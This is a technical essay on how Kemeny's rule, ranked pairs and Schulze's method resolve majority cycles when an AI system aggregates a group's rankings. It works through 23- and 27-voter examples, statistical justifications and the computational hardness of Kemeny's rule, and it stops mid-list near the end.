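# Kemeny, Schulze and Ranked Pairs: Resolving Majority Cycles When an AI System Serves a Group

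## Majority cycles and the job of a completion rule

Kemeny's rule, Schulze's method and ranked pairs are voting rules for elections in which each voter ranks the options from best to worst. They compare the options two at a time, and if one option beats every other by a majority, all three rules elect it. The rules are needed when no option does. This can happen because majority preferences can form a cycle, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a. Whichever option the group then picks, more than half of its members prefer a particular alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, described the problem in 1785 and sketched a solution. John Kemeny proposed his rule in 1959, Nicolaus Tideman published ranked pairs in 1987, and Markus Schulze introduced his method in 1997. Goto, Nakada and Fujishige (2026), in *A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner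 Set*, report that Schulze's method has been used by the Debian Project, which maintains a free operating system, and in elections connected with Wikimedia.

An AI system that serves many people faces the same difficulty. The person or group whose wishes the system should serve is its principal, and the options to be ranked, such as policies for the system or responses to a prompt, are the alternatives. The system can act on one person's ranking, but when the members of a group rank the alternatives differently, it cannot follow all their rankings. It will still do something, so some procedure, whether or not anyone chose it, turns the rankings into one instruction.

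In current practice that procedure is often implicit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and developers fit a reward function to the comparisons, then train the model against it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when people disagree, this statistical fitting also merges their conflicting judgments into a single collective preference and hides how the conflict was resolved. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) proposes making the step explicit. A jury, instead of a single evaluator, would rank the candidate responses to each prompt, a voting rule would merge the jurors' rankings into one, and developers would fit the reward function to the merged ranking.

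Training treats such a jury as one principal, whose wish is whatever the rule outputs. A group treated this way is called a composite principal. The term is a convention and doesn't imply that the members share a wish. Two rules applied to the same ballots can even give the composite principal opposite wishes. Whether an AI system should obey the output is a separate question, and it is hard to answer without knowing what the rules do with the ballots.

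### Profiles, margins and cycles

Suppose that every voter ranks all the alternatives, without ties. The full collection of their rankings is the profile. For any two alternatives x and y, the margin of x over y is a simple difference:

margin(x, y) = (number of voters who prefer x to y) − (number of voters who prefer y to x)

If 12 voters out of 23 prefer x to y, the margin of x over y is 1 and the margin of y over x is −1. With an odd number of voters, every margin is odd, so no margin is zero. The margin graph of a profile has an arrow from x to y, labeled with the margin, whenever a majority prefers x to y. Kemeny's rule, Schulze's method and ranked pairs use only this graph, so each rule gives the same result for two profiles with the same margin graph, even if the profiles differ on every ballot.

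The margin graph can take almost any form, so any pattern of majorities is possible in principle. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) cites a theorem that Debord proved in 1987. It states that any graph with one arrow between every two alternatives and an odd number on each arrow is the margin graph of some profile.

A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other alternative in a head-to-head majority comparison. A majority cycle is a loop of majority preferences, such as a over b, b over c and c over a. An election can have both a Condorcet winner and a cycle among the other alternatives, in which case the cycle affects only the places below the winner. If there are no cycles and no pairwise ties, the majority preferences already form a ranking.

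With only two alternatives, a cycle cannot arise and the case for majority rule is strong. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike, and turns a tie into a win for an alternative when one voter shifts toward it. With three or more alternatives, a group that wants to elect Condorcet winners also needs what Holliday and Pacuit call a backup plan for elections that have none. A completion rule is a voting rule that elects the Condorcet winner when there is one and still gives an answer when there is not. The complete, cycle-free group ranking it outputs is called a resolved ranking. However often cycles occur in real groups, a system that merges rankings automatically needs an answer ready for them.

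### Twenty-three voters and three alternatives

Conitzer and colleagues give a small profile in which the completion rule matters. Four voters rank the alternatives ABC, from most to least preferred, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These majorities, with margins of 1, 3 and 7, form a cycle, so any ranking of A, B and C has to go against at least one of them.

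Condorcet's advice, in the translation that Goto and colleagues print, was to "successively reject from this impossible system the propositions which have the smaller plurality". The smallest lead here is A's single vote over B. Dropping it leaves B over C and C over A, so the group ranking is BCA. Ranked pairs gives this result. The same 23 ballots give CBA under the Borda count, which awards an alternative one point each time a voter ranks it above another (C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20). They give ABC under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places. Neither Borda nor instant runoff is a completion rule, because each can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. Still, all three methods are widely used or discussed, and each picks a different winner here.

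Supporters of A can object to BCA because a majority prefers A to B, and A would have won by 12 to 11 if C had withdrawn. With C present, A comes last and B first, although no voter has changed their mind about A and B. *Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) discusses an election of the same shape and supports both results. The alternative with the narrowest of the three losses should win when all three stand, and the one that beat it should win if only those two stand. The reply to A's supporters is that some majority has to be overruled, and respecting theirs would mean overruling a larger one.

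### Why other alternatives have to count

A's supporters would have no such grievance under a rule that ordered any two alternatives based only on how voters rank those two. This condition is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that a procedure must be a dictatorship if it satisfies independence, turns every possible profile over three or more alternatives into a consistent group ranking, and always places x above y when every voter does. In a dictatorship, one voter's every preference becomes the group's preference, whatever the others think.

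We can use the 23 ballots to show that no completion rule satisfies independence. Suppose one did. If we move C to the bottom of every ballot, A still beats B by 12 to 11 and now beats C unanimously, so A is the Condorcet winner and the rule places A above B. The votes between A and B have not changed, so by independence the rule must also place A above B in the original profile. Moving A to the bottom instead shows that the rule must place B above C, and moving B to the bottom shows that it must place C above A. No ranking can meet all three requirements. Every completion rule therefore lets the order of two alternatives depend, in some profiles, on votes about other alternatives.

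Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concluded that no unique voting rule allows a group of raters to train a model while treating every rater the same. This is right if it means that the theorem does not single out a best rule, but it is a misreading of the theorem if it means that no rule treats raters equally, since Kemeny's rule, Schulze's method and ranked pairs all do. These three rules violate Arrow's independence condition, and Conitzer and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to avoid dictators and vetoes has to weaken that condition.

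Independence was also arguably never worth keeping in full. Holliday and Pacuit argue that a given lead of a over b can be good grounds for ranking a higher in one election and not in another. Suppose three voters cast the ballots abc, bac and cab. Here a beats both rivals by 2 to 1, and the group ranking is abc. Now the second voter swaps a and c, turning bac into bca. No voter has changed the order of a and b, but c now beats a, and the three alternatives form a symmetrical cycle. Any reason for placing a above b is now an equally good reason for placing b above c and c above a. I see no way for someone to defend full independence against this example while also treating all voters alike and all alternatives alike. The example leaves open which votes on other pairs should affect the ranking of a and b, and how much, and the completion rules differ on these questions.

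### Where the three rules agree

They do not go separate ways with three alternatives. If the three margins differ from one another and none is zero, the rules always return the same ranking. Without a cycle they simply return the ranking that the majorities already form. With a cycle, each of them drops the weakest majority, though for its own reason:

- Kemeny's rule looks for the ranking that overrides the smallest total of margins. Every ranking overrides at least one majority in the cycle, so the cheapest choice is to override the smallest one and nothing else.
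- Ranked pairs accepts majorities from the strongest to the weakest and skips any that would close a circle. The two strongest always fit together, and the weakest then closes the circle.
- Schulze's method compares chains of majorities, and a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In the 23-voter election the chain from B through C to A has strength 3, which beats A's direct majority of 1 over B. Any chain that runs against BCA has to use that same majority of 1.

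*p-orderings* (Aazami and Bray, 2025) describes a family of rules that penalize a ranking for each majority it overrides. Under Kemeny's rule, the penalty equals the margin. Ranked pairs corresponds to penalizing large margins so heavily that no number of smaller ones can outweigh them. In the paper's three-candidate cycle, with margins of 1, 3 and 5, the same ranking has the lowest total penalty however steeply penalties rise with the margin. This holds for every such cycle, because overriding the smallest majority is enough to break the cycle and carries the smallest penalty. The rules can disagree only when keeping one large majority means overriding several smaller ones, which requires at least four candidates.

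### Cycles and ties

In the 23-voter election, a majority prefers one option to the other in each pair, and no two margins are equal, but the three majority preferences form a cycle. A completion rule resolves such a cycle from the ballots alone. People sometimes call this "tie-breaking", but the term is ambiguous because it can also refer to resolving equal margins.

The cycle formed by abc, bca and cab is a tie in the strict sense, because every arrow has the same margin of 1. There is no weakest majority to drop, and no rule that treats all voters equally and all alternatives equally can pick a single winner. The group then needs something besides these ballots to decide the winner. Holliday and Pacuit mention an even-chance lottery among the remaining winners, or a runoff in which some of the voters may be different. Aazami and Bray assume distinct, nonzero margins so that such procedures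 don't affect the comparison between rules.

Equal margins become unlikely when voters far outnumber alternatives, as Goto and colleagues note. But when a jury of five ranks four responses, some margins must be equal, because there are six of them and each is 1, 3 or 5. A developer who trains on rankings from small juries will therefore need a tie-breaking procedure as well as a completion rule.

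### Twenty-seven voters and four alternatives

Now let 27 people rank four policies, a, b, c and d, for an AI system that they share.

| Number of voters | Ranking, favourite first |
|---|---|
| 4 | abcd |
| 5 | acdb |
| 6 | bcda |
| 5 | bdac |
| 2 | cdab |
| 5 | dabc |

Sixteen voters rank a above b (4 abcd, 5 acdb, 2 cdab and 5 dabc) and the other 11 rank b above a, so the margin of a over b is 16 − 11 = 5. Counting the other five pairs the same way gives the whole margin graph.

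| Majority preference | Votes for | Votes against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| b over c | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| a over c | 19 | 8 | 11 |
| d over a | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| c over d | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| a over b | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| b over d | 15 | 12 | 3 |

Every policy loses to at least one other, so there is no Condorcet winner. No two margins are equal, so nothing turns on tie-breaking in the strict sense. The arrows form three cycles:

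- a over b, b over d, d over a (margins 5, 3 and 9)
- a over c, c over d, d over a (margins 11, 7 and 9)
- a over b, b over c, c over d, d over a (margins 5, 13, 7 and 9)

All three cycles include the majority for d over a. Removing that majority would break every cycle, but it is the third-strongest of the six and is not the weakest in any of the cycles.

Condorcet's instruction settled the 23-voter election in one step, but it does not work here. Rejecting the smallest majority, b over d, leaves two cycles. Rejecting the next, a over b, leaves one, which remains until c over d is also rejected. The surviving majorities, d over a, a over c and b over c, are consistent, but they place nothing above b or d. As Goto and colleagues stress, Condorcet did allow that a group may need only enough consistency to identify a winner and not a full ranking, but these majorities do not identify a winner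 either.

Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's method each do produce a winner from these 27 ballots, and they produce three different ones.

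## Kemeny's rule: the ranking with the fewest disagreements

Kemeny's rule gives the 27 voters the ranking abcd, so a wins and d comes last. The rule chooses the possible group ranking nearest to the voters' own rankings. Kemeny (1959) proposed the distance used here, now usually called the Kendall tau distance, in *Mathematics without Numbers*. It is the number of pairs of alternatives that two rankings put in opposite orders. For example, abcd and bdac disagree on the order of a and b, a and d, and c and d, so their distance is 3. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, calls this the swap distance, because it is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbors that turns one ranking into the other (here abcd, bacd, badc, bdac).

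For a candidate group ranking r, add up its distances to all the ballots:

K(r) = sum, over all voters, of the distance between r and that voter's ranking

Kemeny's rule selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the voters' pairwise judgments. Each of the 27 voters orders six pairs of policies, which gives 162 judgments, and K(r) is the number of these that ranking r contradicts. Four policies have only 24 possible rankings, so we can check them all by hand, but the work grows very quickly with the number of alternatives.

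### The cheapest way to break every cycle

K(r) can be computed more quickly using only the margin graph. If a ranking could follow the majority on every pair, it would contradict only the minorities, which have 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 members, for a total of 57 disagreements. Ordering a pair against the majority replaces the minority's disagreements with the majority's, which adds the margin to the total. So K(r) is 57 plus the sum of the margins of the majorities that r overturns.

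| Ranking | Majorities overturned (margin) | Disagreements out of 162 |
|---|---|---|
| abcd | d over a (9) | 57 + 9 = 66 |
| dabc | b over d (3), c over d (7) | 57 + 10 = 67 |
| bdac | a over b (5), c over d (7) | 57 + 12 = 69 |

No other ranking has fewer than 71 disagreements.

Minimizing K is therefore the same as breaking every cycle by removing majorities with the smallest possible total margin. The majorities that agree with a ranking all favor the higher-ranked option, so they cannot form a cycle, and the ones the ranking overturns must include at least one from each cycle. Conversely, if removing a set of majorities breaks every cycle, some ranking agrees with all the remaining majorities and so overturns only majorities in the set.

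This explains how a can finish first and d last when 18 of the 27 voters prefer d to a. All three cycles in this election run through the majority for d over a, so overturning that majority breaks them all and adds 9 disagreements. A group that keeps it has to break the cycles elsewhere, and the way that adds the fewest disagreements is to overturn both b over d and c over d, which adds 3 + 7 = 10. Each of those majorities is smaller than the one for d over a, but Kemeny's rule adds their margins together, so two small majorities can outweigh a larger one. The distance between a and d in the ranking doesn't affect the sum, because a voter who prefers d to a adds one disagreement on that pair whether a is one place above d or three.

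Treating a two-thirds majority this way is at least debatable as a compromise, because d's supporters can fairly ask why two weaker majorities should be combined against theirs. The best-known argument for adding margins, which goes back to Condorcet, is about evidence.

### The most likely true ranking

Suppose one ranking of the policies is correct and the voters are trying to find it. Each voter orders each pair correctly with the same probability p, above one half, and every judgment is independent of the others. Condorcet used this model in 1785 and solved it for two and three alternatives. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, showed that Condorcet had proposed a statistically correct rule for finding the most likely ranking, and that this rule is Kemeny's. Young (1995), in *Optimal Voting Rules*, contrasts this approach with the one that followed Arrow. Condorcet treated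 voting as a way to pool information about the correct ranking, so voters who made no errors would all agree.

The derivation is short. If r is the true ranking and the ballots contradict it K(r) times, then the voters made K(r) errors and 162 − K(r) correct judgments. The probability of getting exactly these ballots is

p^(162 − K(r)) × (1 − p)^K(r) = p^162 × ((1 − p)/p)^K(r)

Since p is above one half, (1 − p)/p is less than 1, so each extra disagreement makes the ballots less probable. The ranking with the smallest K therefore makes the ballots most probable and is called the maximum likelihood estimate. We can find it without knowing p. If every ranking was equally likely before the vote, this ranking is also the most likely one afterward.

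Grossi points out a flaw in the setup. Voters who judge each pair independently will sometimes produce a cycle, which a ranked ballot cannot contain. With three alternatives, the chance of a cycle is p(1 − p), or 24% when p is 0.6. Young's derivation drops the requirement that each voter's judgments form a ranking. The usual alternative is a model that Colin Mallows published in 1957, which allows only rankings and multiplies a ballot's probability by a fixed factor φ, between 0 and 1, for each additional pair on which it disagrees with the true ranking. If φ = (1 − p)/p, the two models give the same likelihood ratio between any two possible true rankings, so Kemeny's rule still selects the ranking with the highest likelihood.

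### How strong the evidence is

The most likely of the 24 rankings can still be unlikely. With p = 0.6, each additional disagreement divides a ranking's likelihood by 1.5. The ranking abcd has one disagreement fewer than dabc, so it is only 1.5 times as likely as dabc, and it is about 3.4 times as likely as bdac. Setting p to 0.6 isn't pessimistic, since only 96 of the 162 judgments (59%) agree with abcd.

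If all 24 rankings were equally likely beforehand, the ballots leave abcd with about a 43% chance of being exactly right. Adding up the rankings that begin with each policy gives the chance that it is truly the best:

| Policy | Chance of being truly best, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| a | 46% |
| d | 32% |
| b | 21% |
| c | less than 0.1% |

So a is probably the wrong choice, although it is more likely to be right than any other policy. The chance that a is truly better than d, the pair that caused the problem, is about 52%. If just one of the five voters who voted bdac had put d above b instead, abcd would have 67 disagreements and dabc 66, so d would move from last place to first.

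The right choice of ranking also depends on what the group wants to estimate. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice*, treat a voting rule as a decision under uncertainty, in which the right choice depends on how bad each kind of error would be. The most likely ranking is the right answer if all incorrect rankings are equally bad. But a group that will carry out only one policy should care about which policy is most likely to be best, which may not be the policy at the top of the most likely ranking.

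If the voters are less accurate, with p below about 0.54, b replaces a as the policy most likely to be best, though abcd is still the most likely ranking. The reason is easiest to see when p is very close to one half. Then φ is nearly 1, say 1 − e for some tiny e, and a ranking with K disagreements has a likelihood roughly proportional to 1 − eK. To compare a with b, we add up these likelihoods over the six rankings that start with a and over the six that start with b. Each pair of policies below the top appears equally often in both orders, so those pairs contribute the same amount whichever policy is on top. The two sums therefore differ only because of the number of times voters place another policy above the top one, and this number is lowest for the Borda winner. Here that is b, with a Borda score of 46, compared with 44 for a, 40 for d and 32 for c.

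Condorcet had claimed that an alternative which beats all others is the one most likely to be best. Young (1988) notes that this is not strictly true, and that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate. Azari Soufiani and colleagues construct elections in which the claim fails. Slightly more than half the voters rank A first and B second, while the rest rank B first and A last. A is the Condorcet winner and has an outright majority of first places. But with enough voters and alternatives, B is more likely to be best whenever φ exceeds 1/√2 (p below about 0.59). Choosing the alternative most likely to be best can therefore mean passing over the Condorcet winner, which every completion rule must elect.

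### Which rules can estimate a truth

Kemeny's rule is the best estimate under one particular model of error, but a different model might favor another rule. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) works out when such a model exists. If the model is unrestricted, every rule can be a maximum likelihood estimator, because the model can treat as impossible any set of ballots on which the rule would get the truth wrong. The existence of such a model is no evidence for the rule, so Conitzer and Sandholm require the votes to be independent and identically distributed given the truth.

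Under that requirement, the Borda count and every other rule that awards points by position can be a maximum likelihood estimator of both the true winner and the true ranking. Instant runoff can be one for the ranking but not for the winner. Ranked pairs cannot be one for either, and neither can Copeland's rule, which scores each alternative by its pairwise wins minus its losses. The classification did not include Schulze's method.

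The argument against ranked pairs treats ballots as independent evidence about the true ranking. If the voters are split into two halves and the same ranking is the most likely truth given either half's ballots alone, it is also the most likely truth given all the ballots, because their probability is the product of the probabilities for each half. A rule that returns the same ranking for each half but a different one for the whole electorate therefore cannot be a maximum likelihood estimator, whatever the error model.

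Ranked pairs does exactly this in an election that Conitzer and Sandholm describe. The margins below reproduce the pattern.

| Majority | Margin in one half | Margin in the other | Merged margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| d over a | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| c over d | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| a over c | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| b over d | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| a over b | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| b over c | 6 | 4 | 10 |

In each half, ranked pairs skips the majority for d over a because two larger majorities already place a above d, and it ends with abcd. In the merged election, d over a is the largest majority. Ranked pairs accepts it first, then c over d, and ends with bcda, so the winner of both halves finishes last. Kemeny's rule returns abcd in all three elections. It can't fail this test when the two halves have the same full ranking, because K for the whole electorate is the sum of K for the halves, and a ranking that minimizes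 both parts minimizes the sum. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick used this property in 1978, together with other conditions, to single out Kemeny's rule.

The property holds for rankings but not for winners. If the two halves have different Kemeny rankings, an alternative can top both and still lose the merged election. In Conitzer and Sandholm's terms, Kemeny's rule is an estimator of the true ranking but not of the true winner, which fits the gap between the two in the 27-voter election.

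Passing the test does not make an error model believable either. In the model that yields the Borda winner, each step up the ballot doubles the chance that a voter puts the truly best alternative there. With four policies, the chances are 53% for first place, 27% for second, 13% for third and 7% for fourth. This model is not obviously less realistic than Condorcet's. Applied to the 27 ballots, again with equal prior chances, it gives alternative b a 79% chance of being truly best and alternative a only a 20% chance. The choice between these models decides the winner, so a group would need evidence about how its members make mistakes before choosing one.

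### Testing the premises

In Condorcet's model, voters are equally accurate on every pair. But people may find it easier to tell the best policy from the worst than to order two policies that are next to each other in the true ranking. Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Approach to Vote Aggregation with Variable Probabilities*, studied the model with accuracy that varies in this way. If p is 0.60 for adjacent policies, 0.65 for those two places apart, and 0.70 for the best and the worst, the most likely ranking of the 27-voter election becomes bdac, which is about 2.4 times as likely as abcd. The ranking abcd is less likely because it puts a and d at opposite ends, where voters should make the fewest mistakes, yet 18 of the 27 rank d above a.

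Independence between voters matters just as much. Suppose that the six voters with the ballot bcda all read the same briefing and copied its ranking. Their six ballots then carry only as much information as one. If we count them once, 22 ballots remain, and the most likely ranking becomes dabc, which goes against only the majority for c over d. The winner is now d. We can't tell from the ballots alone whether six voters reached the same ranking independently. This problem would be especially serious for a panel of AI evaluators that share training data, since they may well make the same mistakes.

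The assumption that there is a true ranking at all is harder to check. Azari Soufiani and colleagues also analyze a model in which the truth may be cyclic, with a truly better than b, b than c and c than a, though some people would call such a truth incoherent. The model shows that a's lead over b depends on assuming a true ranking. Without that assumption, b is ahead. If every pattern of true pairwise comparisons is equally likely beforehand and p is 0.6, the chance that some policy is truly better than all the others is only about 12%. If one is, there is a 72% chance that it is b and an 18% chance that it is a.

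The ballots allow a rough check of the model. If abcd is the true ranking and p is 0.6, the chance that 18 or more of 27 independent voters misjudge a and d is about 1 in 200. There are six pairs, so the chance of at least one upset that large is nearer 3 in 100. This counts against the model but doesn't refute it. Azari Soufiani and colleagues show that as more voters are drawn from Mallows's model, the truly best alternative almost certainly becomes the Condorcet winner, so cycles should become rarer as more people vote. If thousands of voters still split two to one around a cycle, that would be decisive evidence against random error about a single true ranking.

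Conflict of interest often explains disagreement better than error does. Conitzer and Sandholm distinguish two views of voting. In one, ballots are noisy estimates of how good the alternatives are. In the other, preferences differ and the vote has to find a compromise. The estimation view suits a jury that ranks four answers to a factual question by accuracy. It suits a shared AI system much less well if 18 people prefer policy d because it gives them more of the system's time, and nine prefer a because it gives more to them. Neither group is mistaken about a and d, and more careful thought would not bring them to agree. There is then no true ranking for abcd to estimate, and p has no meaning.

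Kemeny's rule still has a justification in such a group, but a different one. As Grossi explains, we can look for the unanimous set of ballots closest to the actual one. Bringing all 27 voters to agree on abcd takes 66 swaps of neighboring policies, and no other ranking takes fewer, so abcd is the nearest consensus by this measure. The measure ignores who has to make the swaps and how much they mind. Four voters would make no swaps, five would make two each, sixteen would make three each, and two would make four each. If the swaps correct errors, their distribution hardly matters. If they are concessions, the 18 people who prefer d to a are entitled to ask why the total number of swaps should decide the ranking.

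## Why Kemeny's rule is hard to compute

Finding Kemeny's ranking for the 27 voters required comparing 24 rankings. With m alternatives there are m! = m × (m − 1) × ... × 1 possible rankings, which is about 3.6 million for ten alternatives and 2.4 × 10^18 for twenty. A computer that checked a billion rankings per second would need 77 years to check every ranking of twenty alternatives.

Kemeny's rule is hard to compute because majority cycles can overlap. Overruling the smallest majority in one cycle may leave another cycle intact, so the program has to compare combinations of majorities to overrule. The large number of possible rankings doesn't by itself make the problem hard. Twenty names also have 20! possible orders, and a computer alphabetizes them instantly. An election without cycles or ties is just as easy, because we can count how many others each alternative beats and sort by that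 count.

### What NP-hardness means

Computer scientists usually count an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as the square or the cube. For Kemeny's rule, the standard yes-or-no question is whether some ranking has at most k disagreements. Nobody knows how to answer it in polynomial time, but a yes is easy to confirm by counting the disagreements in such a ranking. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a yes can be confirmed in polynomial time, and it includes many problems in scheduling, routing and packing.

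A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP has a fast translation into it. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists. To show that a new problem is NP-hard, it is enough to find a fast translation from one known NP-hard problem into it.

### Turning arrows into ballots

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won* (1989) that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard. They started from the feedback arc set problem, which is to find the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves a diagram without cycles.

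Richard Karp showed in 1972 that this problem is hard by translating another hard problem into it, that of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every line has a chosen point at one end or both. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2021) write out the translation in *Kemeny Consensus Complexity*. Each point v becomes two points, v and v′, with an arrow from v to v′. Each line between v and w becomes two arrows, from v′ to w and from w′ to v. Every line therefore produces a cycle from v to v′ to w to w′ and back to v. Removing the arrow from v to v′ breaks every cycle that passes through v, so the fewest removals correspond to the fewest chosen points.

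The remaining step is to find ballots that produce a given diagram. David McGarvey published a way to do this in 1953. For each arrow from x to y, add two voters:

- The first ranks x, then y, then all the other alternatives in some fixed order.
- The second ranks all the other alternatives in the reverse order, then x, then y.

Both voters prefer x to y, and their votes on every other pair cancel out. Among our four policies, the ballots dabc and cbda represent an arrow from d to a. Once every arrow has its two voters, each arrow has a margin of 2 and every unconnected pair is tied. Overturning any majority then adds exactly 2 disagreements, so a Kemeny ranking overturns as few majorities as possible. The arrows for those overturned majorities are a solution to the original feedback arc set problem. The translation is fast because it needs only two ballots per arrow.

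### Three voters are enough

McGarvey's construction needs two new voters for every arrow, so it leaves open whether the problem can be hard for a jury of four or five. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, traces how researchers showed that the problem is hard with fewer voters. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that four are enough to make it NP-hard. Their result extends to every larger even number, because adding two ballots with opposite rankings leaves every margin unchanged. Therese Biedl and colleagues corrected a minor error in the proof in 2009.

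Hardness took longer to prove for odd numbers of voters, because the margin graph of an odd electorate has an arrow between every two alternatives, so a translation can't leave any pair unconnected. In 2006 Noga Alon proved that feedback arc set is still hard on such graphs, which had been an open question since 1992. Georg Bachmeier and colleagues then proved that Kemeny's rule is hard with only seven voters in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017).

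Peters proves hardness for three voters, and therefore for every fixed number from three up. With two voters the problem is easy. Any pair they rank differently adds one disagreement in either order, so each voter's ballot is a Kemeny ranking. The new proof starts from the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups, left and right, so that as many lines as possible run between them. Each point becomes six blocks of alternatives, A to F, with majorities chosen so that exactly two orders, ABCDEF and DAEBFC, give the fewest disagreements. One order stands for left and the other for right. Each line adds two more alternatives, which together add fewer disagreements when the ends of the line are in different groups, so a Kemeny ranking gives the best division.

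An AI model, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, found this translation in July 2026. It first solved the case of five voters after working alone for almost seven hours, then the case of three in about four more hours. Peters simplified the argument, partly with AI help, and the proof checker Lean has confirmed that it is correct. Madarasi (2026) independently proved the same result in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*.

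Madarasi also shows that the problem is easy when every pairwise majority is larger than two-thirds of the voters, because there are then no cycles. A voter can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle (a over b, b over c, c over a), so those majorities average at most two-thirds of the vote. When majorities are exactly two-thirds, the problem can be NP-hard. The three-voter proofs use elections in which every pair splits two to one, so a developer can't avoid the problem by keeping the jury small, but can avoid it by limiting the number of alternatives, however many people vote.

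### Naming the winner and checking the ranking

Finding only the winner under Kemeny's rule is no easier than finding a full ranking, even though the winner is all an AI system needs if it will carry out only one policy. As *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* recounts, Edith Hemaspaandra, Holger Spakowski and Jörg Vogel proved in 2005 that deciding whether a given alternative comes first in some Kemeny ranking is complete for the complexity class Θ₂ᵖ.

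This class contains the problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could submit one batch of NP questions and get all the answers at once. For policy a and the 27 voters, the batch has two questions for each k from 0 to 162. The first is whether any ranking has at most k disagreements, and the second is whether any ranking with a on top does. Policy a wins if the answers to both questions change from no to yes at the same k, and both change at 66. For policy d, the answer to the second question changes at 67, so d loses. "Complete" means that every other problem in the class translates into this one.

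It is also harder to prove that a candidate wins than to prove that it has a low score. The ranking abcd shows that a can reach 66 disagreements, but not that d can't reach 65. *Very Hard Electoral Control Problems* (2018) notes that the winner problem is outside NP unless NP equals coNP, the class of problems for which a "no" answer is easy to confirm. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ.

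The same gap affects anyone auditing an announced ranking. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved that deciding whether a given ranking is a Kemeny ranking is coNP-complete, and Madarasi extended this to three ballots. If a developer announces abcd, an outsider with the ballots can quickly confirm the 66 disagreements, and can prove the announcement wrong by finding a better ranking. But if nobody finds one, the announcement may still be wrong, because the search may have missed a better ranking.

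Some elections do have a short proof of optimality. For the 27 voters, we need only two of the three cycles, a over b over d over a and a over c over d over a. Every ranking overturns at least one majority in each. We assign a weight of 3 to each majority in the first cycle and 6 to each in the second. The majority for d over a is in both cycles, so its total weight is 9, which equals its margin. No other majority's weight exceeds its margin. Every ranking therefore adds at least 3 + 6 = 9 disagreements to the unavoidable 57, and abcd is optimal because it adds exactly 9.

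A developer could publish such a proof with the ranking, and a group that has to trust the result should probably ask for one. But unless NP equals coNP, some elections have no short proof of any kind.

### Exact rankings for moderate numbers of alternatives

NP-hardness concerns how computing time grows in the worst case, so it does not rule out exact answers for menus of realistic size. There are also much faster methods than trying every ranking.

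One of them, dynamic programming, builds the best ranking of a large set from the best rankings of smaller ones. For any set S of alternatives, let T(S) be the fewest disagreements with which we can rank S alone, and let N(x, y) be the number of voters who prefer x to y. Some alternative x has to come last in S. Placing it there contradicts every voter who prefers x to another member of S, and this cost doesn't depend on how the others are ordered. So, starting from T = 0 for the empty set,

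T(S) = minimum over x in S of [ T(S without x) + sum of N(x, y) over the other members y of S ]

In the 27-voter election, the best ranking of a, b and c alone has 26 disagreements. Placing d last adds 18 + 12 + 10 = 40 more, for a total of 66. The lowest totals with c, a or b last are 67, 73 and 80.

| Alternatives | Rankings to try (m!) | Sets to store (2^m) | Choices of last place to compare |
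|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10^18 | 1,048,576 | about 10.5 million |
| 30 | about 2.7 × 10^32 | about 1.1 billion | about 16 billion |

A laptop can easily handle 20 alternatives. But each additional alternative doubles the size of the table, and at 40 it would have about a trillion entries.

Beyond that, the usual method is integer programming. Each pair of alternatives gets a variable that is 1 if the first ranks above the second and 0 otherwise, and each set of three gets two conditions that rule out a cycle in either direction. An election with 100 alternatives has 4,950 pairs and 323,400 conditions. The solver first lets the variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the number of disagreements. If all the values are 0 or 1, the ranking is optimal. Otherwise the solver has to split the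 problem into cases, and in hard elections the number of cases becomes very large.

Shrinking the problem first helps. If every alternative in one group beats every alternative in another, every Kemeny ranking puts the whole first group above the second, so we can rank the groups separately and join the results. Betzler, Bredereck and Niedermeier, in *Partial Kernelization for Rank Aggregation*, used similar reductions to find optimal rankings for real web-search and sports data with more than 100 alternatives.

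The 27-voter election does not split into groups, because one of its cycles runs through all four policies. We can still settle some pairs in advance:

- Suppose a ranking has c above a. Moving c down to just below a saves 11 disagreements and costs at most 7, for passing d. So every Kemeny ranking has a above c.
- Suppose it has c above b. Since a is above c, only d can stand between them. Moving c below b saves 13 and again costs at most 7, so b is above c.
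- Suppose it has b above a. Only d can stand between them, because c is below a. Moving b below a saves 5 and costs at most 3, so a is above b.

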